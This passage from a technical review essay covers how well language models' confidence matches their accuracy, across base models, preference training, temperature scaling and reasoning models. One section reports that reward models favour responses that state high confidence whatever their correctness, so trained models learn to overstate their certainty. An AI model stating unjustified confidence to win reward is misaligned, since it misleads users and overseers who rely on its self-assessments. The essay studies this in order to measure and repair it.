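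P(IK) also depends on the text in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. On math problems, hints with wrong reasoning produced lower scores than good hints but still partly misled the predictor.

### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

Lettered options avoid the problem of different wordings, but most questions don't come with options. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure calibration on open questions by sampling:

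1. Put five worked examples and the question in the prompt, and sample 50 answers at temperature 1.
2. Reduce each answer to its core, so that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" both become "Paris", and group answers with the same meaning. Simple text matching is enough for bare numbers, while a second language model handles full sentences.
3. Take the commonest group as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the confidence.
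4. Record whether that answer matches the reference answer.
5. Repeat for up to 10,000 questions and compare confidence with the share of answers that are right.

The last step uses a smoothed version of ECE, which averages over nearby confidence levels instead of sorting answers into bins. At a temperature of 1, the samples follow the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature would make the most common answer appear more often and raise the confidence.

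This procedure does not guarantee calibration, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) describes this kind of confidence as "an agreement quantity, not a correctness quantity". The procedure also makes models look slightly overconfident. If a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5, the more common one will by chance make up about 56% of 50 samples on average. This bias makes a finding of good calibration less likely.

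### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

Pretraining never groups answers by meaning, so it isn't obvious why a base model should be calibrated at the level of meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues consider a model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Someone could lower the model's loss on those questions without knowing any of the answers, by multiplying the probability of every wording in the most common group by some factor k below 1 and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1.

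If the confidence is c and the share of right answers is a, the average log loss per question changes by

log(1 − c + ck) − a · log k

With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best choice is k = 0.643, which lowers the confidence to exactly 0.6 and reduces the loss by 0.023. If the model had been right 70% of the time, the best choice would have been k = 1, which changes nothing. In general, the slope of this expression with respect to log k is c − a at k = 1. The expression is convex in log k, so when c = a, no other k can do better than k = 1.

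The theorem extends this to every confidence level at once. A model is perfectly calibrated if and only if its expected loss cannot be lowered by any adjustment in which k depends only on the model's confidence. This holds for any model, any set of questions and any way of grouping the answers. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if such adjustments can lower its expected loss by very little.

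Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simpler argument of the same kind in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They rescale all text probabilities above one threshold and show that the slope of the loss equals the miscalibration at that threshold. Their condition is much weaker because it applies at only one threshold. Even a model that gives all texts the same probability would satisfy it.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

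The theorem does not show that real base models are calibrated. Calibration requires pretraining to find and make these improvements until none remain, and a language model can only make them one token at a time.

Suppose a model is asked which city hosted the 1924 Summer Olympics, and its confidence in Paris should fall from 0.7 to 0.6. An answer that starts with "The" could still name Paris or another city. The right adjustment multiplies each token's probability by 1 − g + kg, where g is the chance that an answer continuing from that token will mean "Paris", and then rescales. With k = 0.643, the first token's probabilities change as follows.

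| First token | Probability before | g | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.50 | 1 | 0.43 |
| "The" | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| "Rome" | 0.10 | 0 | 0.13 |

To make this change, the model needs its overall confidence of 0.7 before it writes anything, because k depends on it. It also needs g for each possible token. For Paris, it needs the probability that it will give that answer, not whether the answer is correct.

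The full argument has several steps, and Nakkiran and colleagues prove only some of them.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Perfect calibration is equivalent to having no loss-reducing adjustment based on confidence | Proved |
| If the model can easily compute g at every token, a small added circuit can make the adjustment | Proved |
| Training can easily learn adjustments that are this simple to represent | Conjectured |
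| Pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Conjectured, with a proof of a weaker statement |
| A base model will be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone | Conjectured and tested by experiment |

The last step also simplifies the second by checking only whether the model can predict its answers before the first token, which Nakkiran and colleagues expect to be the hardest point to do so. A model often can't do this when it must work through a problem before it answers, so they expected calibration to be worse with written reasoning, and found that it was on math.

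### Results for direct answers

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which was designed to be hard for GPT models). Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. This was true even for the math problems, where an answer without any working is often a guess.

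Calibration showed no trend with accuracy, which served as a stand-in for the model's capability, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. In the 2022 results on lettered options, however, larger models were better calibrated. The two results use different measures, and answering a lettered question also requires connecting a letter with an option, which small models may do badly.

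Some models, especially Qwen ones, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt called for a single word. On the math problems, the researchers dropped short-format answers that had more than 15 characters before the first line break. This keeps written-out reasoning out of the short-format results, but it also slightly favors the theory because it removes cases in which the theory predicts poor calibration.

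To test the condition itself, they trained small adapters (sets of extra weights added to a model) on five Qwen2.5 base models of different sizes. Given only a GSM8K question, each adapter had to predict the distribution of the model's final answers over 50 samples. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They then compared each adapter's remaining error with the original model's calibration error, for each model size and three styles of answer. The model was well calibrated where the adapter predicted its answers well.

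The result fits the theory, but it rests on 15 points from one dataset. The adapter error was large only for the points with written reasoning and for the smallest model answering in full sentences. So among direct answers, only one case shows calibration failing where the condition fails.

Longer answers remain largely untested in base models. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, left base models out of their tests of long scientific answers because these models understood the task too poorly. They included base models in a multiple-choice test, where ECE was substantially higher on multi-step problems than on the factual questions of MMLU. Good calibration on GSM8K with sampled answers therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration when the same problems are multiple choice.

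### Calibrated to the text

In the formula for the change in loss, a is the share of questions on which the reference text falls in the model's most common group. In pretraining, the reference is the text that comes next. The argument holds even if that text is false, so it predicts that the model will be calibrated to the text, and to the facts only where the text is accurate.

A base model can be well calibrated to its training text and still be wrong about the facts. If four out of five texts about dyslexia repeat a myth, a model calibrated to those texts gives the myth a probability of 0.8.

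A standard test would barely detect this. Suppose a model answers 250 of 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.8. The text is reliable on 200 of these, and the model gets 160 right. On the other 50 it repeats a myth, so the share of right answers in the group falls from 0.80 to 0.64. If the other 750 questions are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is only 0.04, about the same as the lowest figures that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured for base models on MMLU. If the answer key contains the same myths, those 50 answers are marked right and the measured overconfidence disappears.

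Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated base model must produce some false statements even if its training text contains none. When a fact follows no pattern, such as a person's birthday, the error rate should be at least about the share of such facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These invented answers tend to vary. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for one author's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. Sampled confidence should therefore be low for invented answers but high for a widely repeated myth.

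Krestnikov (2026) tested the effect of repeated errors in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on math problems that each appeared with one right and one wrong solution. Each model's score is the share of probability it gives the right solution, measured against every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59% when the errors were random. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% for solutions of equal length. Models with up to 3 billion parameters also stayed within one percentage point of 50% on the consistent errors.

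When the false rule was more common than the true one, the models usually gave the false solution the higher probability. They did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were false. So in this setting, training did not protect the models against a consistent, common error. The one exception was a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in each solution, where the right solution kept 55.6% of the probability. The text is artificial and the models are small, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Real training text also contains evidence against many myths, and these problems lacked such evidence.

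### Base models and misconceptions

Lin and colleagues ran the first direct test on real misconceptions, using TruthfulQA's 817 questions and mostly base models. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that you can't see anything in it, while the largest replied that you get seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on trivia questions that had the same sentence structure but didn't involve a misconception, which suggests that they had learned the myths as well as the facts.

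GPT-3's score is biased downward because Lin and colleagues removed questions that it consistently answered correctly from just over half of the set. The trend with size also appears in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which they did not use to select questions.

Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the answer options were labelled with letters, and that larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones. In the multiple-choice version by Lin and colleagues, the model assigned a probability to each answer without seeing the options together, and no model did significantly better than guessing. A list that puts a popular myth next to its correction may resemble a quiz, where the correction is usually the answer. If so, both results would follow from predicting text well. Kadavath and colleagues state that their analysis does not distinguish "the truth"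 from "what humans say".

Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, which they did not test, as a dataset on which base models may well be miscalibrated. Their theory strictly requires the test questions and answers to come from the same distribution as the training text. They assume that pretraining text is broad enough to meet this condition for ordinary questions, but they do not extend this assumption to questions about common misconceptions.

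Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested OLMo 3 base model checkpoints from different points in pretraining. They gave each checkpoint a prompt containing obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", each correctly labeled. They then compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" for common misconceptions and for surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Performance repeatedly rose and fell between checkpoints, while accuracy on ordinary tests stayed stable.

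These swings make it risky to treat one base checkpoint as the starting point for a comparison. In another of their tests, on simple arithmetic with a misleading pattern in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and returned to 82% within about 40 billion tokens of training. If a released base model came from a low point, researchers could credit supervised fine-tuning with a recovery that more pretraining would also have produced.

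The misconception test measures accuracy, so a model could fail it and still be calibrated to its text. The test's prompt also has the same weakness as simple probing datasets, because in every labeled example the claim that sounds true is true. A model that answers wrongly about Mercury may lack information about the length of Mercury's day, or it may have that information but answer by how the claim sounds.

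## Measuring what preference training does to calibration

Base models are often well calibrated because log loss penalizes probabilities that differ from the frequencies in the text. Preference training replaces this loss with a reward for responses that a judge likes. Most comparisons find that the resulting models are overconfident, but they differ on how much of the overconfidence comes from the preference stage and how easily researchers can correct it.

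### The GPT-4 plots

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU and recorded the probability it gave to each answer letter, A to D. The plots group these probabilities into bins and show how often the options in each bin were correct. ECE was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after training with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm developers often use for RLHF.

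The caption does not give the size of the subset, the prompt or the number of bins. OpenAI also withheld the training method and data, and showed no checkpoint between the pretrained and post-trained models. The difference in calibration therefore combines the effects of everything OpenAI did after pretraining, including extra rewards from classifiers that checked whether GPT-4 refused harmful requests properly.

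How bad an ECE of 0.074 is depends on whether it covers all four options or only the chosen one, which isn't reported. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of MMLU questions correctly. If a model with that accuracy put all its probability on one letter every time, it would be overconfident by 0.136 on its chosen letters and underconfident by about 0.045 on each of the other three. Its ECE would be 0.136 for the chosen letters alone, or 0.068 for all four. If the subset was about as hard as the whole test, 0.074 is either about half as bad as complete certainty or about equally bad.

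A change in accuracy probably doesn't explain the result, since the base and tuned models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy rose a lot after RLHF, although OpenAI did not check the later training data for overlap with the test. Preference training can apparently make answers more truthful while making probabilities less calibrated. Judges who know that a saying is a myth will approve of the true answer, but they don't reward the model for giving an answer a probability of 0.7.

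### Why a preference reward sharpens probabilities

RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the distribution π that maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting distribution π₀. The solution is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for response y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this solution π\*. The quantity that training maximizes equals β log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π\*, and that divergence is zero only when π = π\*. DPO aims at a distribution of the same form, without fitting a separate reward model.

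Nakkiran and colleagues use this operation, called exponential tilting, in their theory of base-model calibration. There, log loss determines how far to tilt the distribution, and the best tilt removes miscalibration. Preference training instead tilts the distribution according to the reward, which is not a proper scoring rule.

Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3, and A is right on 70% of such questions. Preference training will make this model overconfident even if the judge gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. The average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, a difference of 0.4. If the penalty for moving away from the base model has strength β = 0.1, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, and the probability of A rises to 0.99. With β = 1, it rises to 0.78, and only an infinitely strong penalty would keep it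 at 0.7.

A simple way to model this effect is to raise every probability to a power and rescale. That is exactly what the formula gives when the reward rises in proportion to the log of the starting probability, so that judges favor the answers the model already rates as likely. With a power of 2.5:

- 0.7^2.5 = 0.410 and 0.3^2.5 = 0.049
- 0.410 / (0.410 + 0.049) = 0.89, which leaves 0.11 for B

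A is still right 70% of the time, so the model's probability of 0.89 is now overconfident by 0.19. Applying a temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature of 2.5 turns 0.89 and 0.11 back into 0.7 and 0.3.

### What one temperature can repair

Kadavath and colleagues measured the calibration of RLHF models they had trained from their own base models to be helpful and harmless. Calibration looked very poor at first, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed it on three different tests. They describe this as a quick experiment and report the results as curves, without ECE values.

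Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number and never changes which option has the highest probability. If it corrects the model's confidence across thousands of answers, the probabilities must still have contained information about which answers were likely to be right, and training had mostly changed their scale. That information could be about truth or about which answers people accept.

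A single temperature can't correct a model when training sharpens some answers more than others. Suppose training sharpened a model's trivia answers by a power of 2.5 and left its arithmetic answers alone. A temperature of 2.5 would return a trivia answer's probability from 0.89 to its original 0.7, but it would also lower a well-calibrated 0.7 in arithmetic to 0.58. A temperature also can't restore the original ranking of the answers. If judges prefer a myth so strongly that training lowers the true answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.3, raising the temperature only brings both answers closer to 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that a temperature can't fix.

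*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports less successful attempts to repair calibration. The researchers fitted a single temperature on a general set of instructions and responses, then tested it on other tasks. They also trained an extra layer that takes the model's last hidden state and predicts a separate temperature for each token.

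| ECE on MMLU | No repair | One temperature | One per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |

The single temperature did little for the smaller Llama model, partly because of the text used to fit it. Most tokens in a response are not answers, so a temperature that works for them may not work for answer letters. Separate temperatures improve ECE substantially, but the gains look modest when Brier scores are compared with that of a constant prediction. Llama 2 7B Chat answered 47.4% of the questions correctly, so always predicting 0.474 would give a Brier score of 0.249. Separate temperatures improved the model's score from 0.313 to 0.227, only slightly better than the constant prediction.

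### Preference collapse and repair by fine-tuning

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model favors the preferred response more strongly than the judges do. This can happen with the DPO loss. Suppose 55% of judges prefer response A to response B, and the model starts with equal probabilities for both. The loss is lowest when β times the change in log odds equals log(0.55/0.45), which is 0.20. With β = 0.1, the log odds change by 2.0, and A ends up with 88% of the probability that the two responses share, even though the preference probability inside the loss matches the judges' 55%.

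Xiao and colleagues propose that this habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter. Their main experiments test a way to fix the miscalibration, not this explanation for it. They fine-tuned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using log loss on the correct letter. Like pretraining, this uses a proper scoring rule, but applies it to correct answers instead of ordinary text. The table shows ECE for the chosen letter on 2,000 other questions from the same three datasets.

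| Model trained with DPO | No repair | One temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

The first column overstates the usual damage because Xiao and colleagues chose models with notably poor calibration. They left out the official Llama 3.1 8B chat model partly because it was fairly well calibrated in their tests.

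The advantage of fine-tuning also depends on the definition of ECE. When ECE included the probabilities of all the answer letters, a single temperature gave a lower error than fine-tuning in all three models (0.034 to 0.040, against 0.058 to 0.080). On a science test outside the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning did much better than a single temperature for OLMo 2 and Mistral, and about as well for Tülu.

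GPT-4 preferred the repaired models' responses to the originals' 47% to 62% of the time. A model can therefore be made less overconfident about answer letters while keeping most of what judges like about its responses.

### Separating SFT from preference training

The GPT-4 plots show the combined effect of all the later training stages, as does Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment with chat templates. Nakkiran and colleagues separated the effects of SFT and DPO by comparing the Mistral 7B base model with a version trained with SFT and another trained with SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated when confidence was measured by sampling, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated.

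They attribute the result to the loss functions, since pretraining and SFT use a proper scoring rule on text and DPO does not. Their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO but doesn't rule it out. The evidence also comes from a single family of models, and the DPO stage introduced new data along with the new loss, so the comparison can't show that the loss alone was responsible.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused much of the harm to calibration. They fine-tuned the LLaMA 7B base model on equal-sized samples from Alpaca, a dataset that a GPT model generated from 175 human-written examples, and OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers. They then measured the calibration of token probabilities on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia articles and on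 MMLU.

Calibration generally got worse, more so with Alpaca than with OpenAssistant. It worsened less with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more damage because its examples are so alike. They found that its responses were more tightly clustered in meaning, but they did not test the effect of diversity separately from other differences between the datasets.

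These results are compatible with the theory about log loss. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so training on it favors calibration, but only on text like the training data and only while the loss on new text keeps falling. Zhu and colleagues trained on a small dataset for three passes, which can improve a model's fit to those examples and worsen it elsewhere. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass, but its calibration worsened in later passes, as expected from overfitting.

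When Zhu and colleagues added a PPO stage after SFT on Alpaca, ECE did not rise significantly, even after three passes. This is only weak evidence that RLHF is harmless, because they used LoRA, which had also limited the damage from SFT, and started from the model that SFT had damaged most. The rewards also came from a model trained on GPT-4's rankings of responses to Alpaca instructions, so PPO covered much the same material as SFT.

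SFT and preference training can both contribute to miscalibration. In the OLMo 2 results from Tan and colleagues, the ECE of token probabilities was already high after SFT, and DPO raised it further. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), however, compares image question-answering models before and after fine-tuning and reports that calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on.

### Rewards for sounding confident

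Preference training can also change the confidence a model states in words. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two SFT models with their preference-tuned versions, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO. The models answered questions from CommonsenseQA and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT models used a wide range of ratings, while the preference-tuned models mostly gave high ones.

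To look for a cause, Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher rewards to responses that state high confidence. They took preferred and rejected responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and made two copies of each. One copy ended with a random confidence score from 7 to 10, and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. They tested both a standard reward model and a DPO model, whose probability ratios can serve as rewards. Both consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even for the rejected responses.

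The scores were random, so they were unrelated to whether a response was right. The reward therefore favored confidence that the response did not justify. A model trained on such a reward learns to state the confidence that is rewarded, so its stated confidence is poor evidence of how likely it is to be right.

This bias can't be the whole explanation, because Leng and colleagues found in their own training runs that standard PPO worsened the calibration of stated confidence even though the training prompts did not ask for confidence scores. The model may have learned from rewards for a confident tone and carried this over to its ratings, but the test with random scores doesn't show that. Standard PPO also lowered AUROC compared with SFT, while accuracy generally rose. Stated confidence had therefore become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which a change of scale alone would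 not cause.

Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. In the version called PPO-M, they retrained the reward model to favor high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. In PPO-C, they kept the reward model and adjusted its output:

adjusted reward = r + 2 · (r − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the response without its confidence score, r̄ is a running average of past rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. A response with a reward of 1.5 gets an adjusted reward of 1.9 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.2 if it states 0.2. A response with a reward of 0.5 gets 0.1 if the model states 0.9.

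Both repairs lowered ECE compared with standard PPO. On the GSM8K math problems, for example, PPO-M lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B by 0.064 and raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. But the PPO-C reward is not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in the stated confidence s, so the expected reward is highest at s = 1 when a response's expected quality is above average and at s = 0 when it is below average, rather than at an intermediate value such as 0.7.

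Both repairs tie stated confidence to the reward model's score for a response, without checking the response against a known correct answer. This improves calibration only as far as the score agrees with correctness. The two often agree on math problems, but much less when the judges share a misconception.

### When stated confidence works better

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the confidence chat models state is often better calibrated than their answer probabilities. They tested five models on trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA. They estimated the answer probabilities from 10 samples, because most of the models were commercial products that didn't reveal token probabilities. With the simplest prompt, the model gave an answer and a probability that it was right. With another, it gave four guesses with a probability for each, and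 the guess it rated most likely counted as the answer.

| ECE on science questions | Share of 10 samples | One guess | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

On trivia, even the single stated probability beat the estimates from samples for all five models. On science questions, the large gains came from asking for four guesses. This seems to work mostly by lowering confidence in the top answer, since the model has to leave some probability for the others. Tian and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes as low-confidence answers are left out, which depends on both overall accuracy and how well confidence ranks the answers. On the science questions, asking for four guesses instead of one improved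 this measure only slightly for two of the five models and not at all for the other three.

These results are compatible with those of Leng and colleagues. Tian and colleagues compared two kinds of confidence within finished chat models, while Leng and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after preference training. Preference training may make both kinds less calibrated and still leave stated confidence the better calibrated of the two.

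Stated confidence was much less well calibrated on questions about common misconceptions. With one guess, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.024 on trivia and 0.350 on TruthfulQA, which tests such misconceptions. The gap could have arisen because GPT-4's confidence followed popular belief, because it had learned some of the myths as facts, or because the language model that graded the answers rejected correct ones that didn't match the reference.

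Tan and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 7B on trivia and found that its stated confidence was worse calibrated than its token probabilities after both SFT and DPO, but slightly better after RLVR. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found that the percentages stated by six pairs of open models were nearly always less useful than a constant forecast of 25%.

The difference is probably due in part to the models tested. Four of the five in the 2023 study were large commercial systems, and the gains were least consistent for the only open one, Llama 2 70B Chat. OLMo 2 7B is a tenth the size of that model.

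The results also depend on what stated confidence is compared with. Tan and colleagues used average token probabilities, whereas Tian and colleagues used the share of 10 samples that gave the most common answer. With only 10 samples, that share would average about 0.62 for two equally likely answers, rather than 0.5. But taking 20 samples didn't meaningfully improve the results for ChatGPT, so the small number of samples doesn't explain everything.

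The sampling settings made the baseline even easier to beat for the Claude models. Tian and colleagues used the default setting, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of 0.7. If the first token of an answer has a probability of 0.7 or more, the model always picks it. An answer that should get a confidence of 0.7 can therefore get a sampled confidence of 1.

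Changing the prompt alone can determine whether stated confidence is better or worse calibrated than confidence estimated from samples. On the science questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.065 when it gave four guesses, but 0.340 when it gave one answer first and its probability in a second turn. The ECE for samples was 0.256. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues requested a percentage for every option, including those the model would not have chosen, so their result is only weak evidence of how well a model rates its own answer.

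## Measuring confidence in reasoning-trained models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers against a key instead of having a judge rate them, so a model gets no extra reward for sounding sure. Studies still disagree about how reasoning training affects calibration. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found reasoning models better calibrated than ordinary chat models in almost every test, while *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that RLVR made a model more overconfident. Most of the conflict arises because the two papers compared different kinds of models and measured confidence differently.

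### Reasoning models and chat models

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with chat models from the same families. Each model worked through a question, assessed its own confidence and then chose one of ten labels, from "almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The study used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two of the datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain factual questions, on which written reasoning does little for accuracy, so a difference in calibration there is unlikely to come from one model being better at the task.

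The paper reports that the reasoning model had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. Its full results support only 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly worse ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct on one set of math questions (0.105 against 0.094). The main results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimals on every test, so at least one set is probably a copying error. Excluding those two models, the reasoning model did better in 20 of 24 comparisons.

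The size of the advantage depends heavily on how the model states its confidence. The table shows ECE for the ten labels and for a plain number such as 0.95.

| Model | TriviaQA, labels | TriviaQA, number | NonambigQA, labels | NonambigQA, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.129 | 0.195 | 0.297 | 0.374 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 0.042 | 0.184 | 0.195 | 0.380 |
| GLM-4 | 0.084 | 0.103 | 0.246 | 0.217 |
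| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 0.029 | 0.080 | 0.209 | 0.306 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.302 | 0.357 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 0.104 | 0.133 | 0.288 | 0.330 |

When the models express confidence as labels, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA is a third of its chat counterpart's. When they use plain numbers, the two models' ECEs are nearly the same, and on NonambigQA two of the three reasoning models are worse calibrated than their counterparts. The reasoning models' advantage in AUROC is much more consistent. With plain numbers, all three had a higher AUROC than their counterparts on both datasets, for example 0.806 against 0.735 for the Qwen pair on TriviaQA. The paper therefore gives stronger evidence for better discrimination than for better calibration, which is its headline claim.

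### How written reasoning affects stated confidence

R1-Distill-Qwen learned to reason by imitating another model, DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning of its own. A third model in the study, OR1-Preview, started from R1-Distill-Qwen and added RLVR, so comparing the two gives a rough test of RLVR's effect. With RLVR, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.052 on TriviaQA and from 0.195 to 0.219 on NonambigQA. These increases may be noise, because R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE had standard deviations of about 0.014 and 0.021 on these sets when Yoon and colleagues resampled the questions. On the four harder sets, accuracy rose by two to five points and ECE fell slightly. In this model family, the large improvement over the chat model appeared with imitated reasoning, before RLVR was added.

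To find out which part of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues edited it and had the model answer again from the edited text. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the reasoning for two of the versions.

| Reasoning given to the model (TriviaQA) | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 |
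| Without hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking harmed calibration the most, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring and revising improve it. The edit probably removed other things too. In the paper's own example, about which country awards the Order of the Elephant, the shortened version omits all the hedges as well as the discarded alternatives.

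Deleting only the hedges more than doubled ECE but left accuracy unchanged. The model became overconfident and almost always reported either 95% or 65% confidence. Its stated confidence must therefore depend partly on how tentative the preceding text sounds. AUROC still improved, because answers given at 95% were mostly right and those given at 65% were mostly wrong.

This kind of reasoning also improves calibration in ordinary chat models. With three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning in the prompt, ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.135 to 0.091 in Qwen2.5-Instruct, from 0.118 to 0.096 in EXAONE-3.5-Instruct and from 0.150 to 0.029 in GLM-4. The drop for GLM-4 overstates the gain, because the comparison used a two-turn prompt that worked poorly for that model. With the standard prompt, its ECE was 0.084. Still, with three examples and no additional training, GLM-4 was about as well calibrated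 as GLM-Z1, the reasoning model from the same family.

Qwen3 can reason at length or skip the reasoning, depending on the prompt, so researchers can compare the two modes using the same weights. In a version of the test that used only verbal labels, turning reasoning on lowered ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778. But calibration did not reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues forced models to reason for longer by adding "Wait" at the end of their reasoning.

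### Confidence before and after RLVR

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* tracks the confidence of Qwen3-8B during GRPO training on math problems. The paper labels the starting model "Base", but it is a finished chat model with its reasoning mode off. After about 120 steps, its mean confidence on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam, had risen from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average over five math tests, with confidence measured by token probability.

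Ordinary ECE fell across the same five tests, from 0.311 to 0.248 by token probability and from 0.435 to 0.372 by stated confidence. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Positive calibration error, as the paper defines it, is the sum of some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE. But after training it is 0.362, while ECE is 0.248. Perhaps it was averaged over only the overconfident answers. A model with a mean confidence of 0.98 that gets 42.5% of the AIME problems right must have an ECE of at least 0.555, but the reported values are 0.370 by token probability and 0.515 by stated confidence. The plot of mean confidence may use a different measure from the results table.

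The same inequality lets us compare papers that report only accuracy and ECE. ECE is never smaller than mean confidence minus accuracy, so mean confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE. It equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

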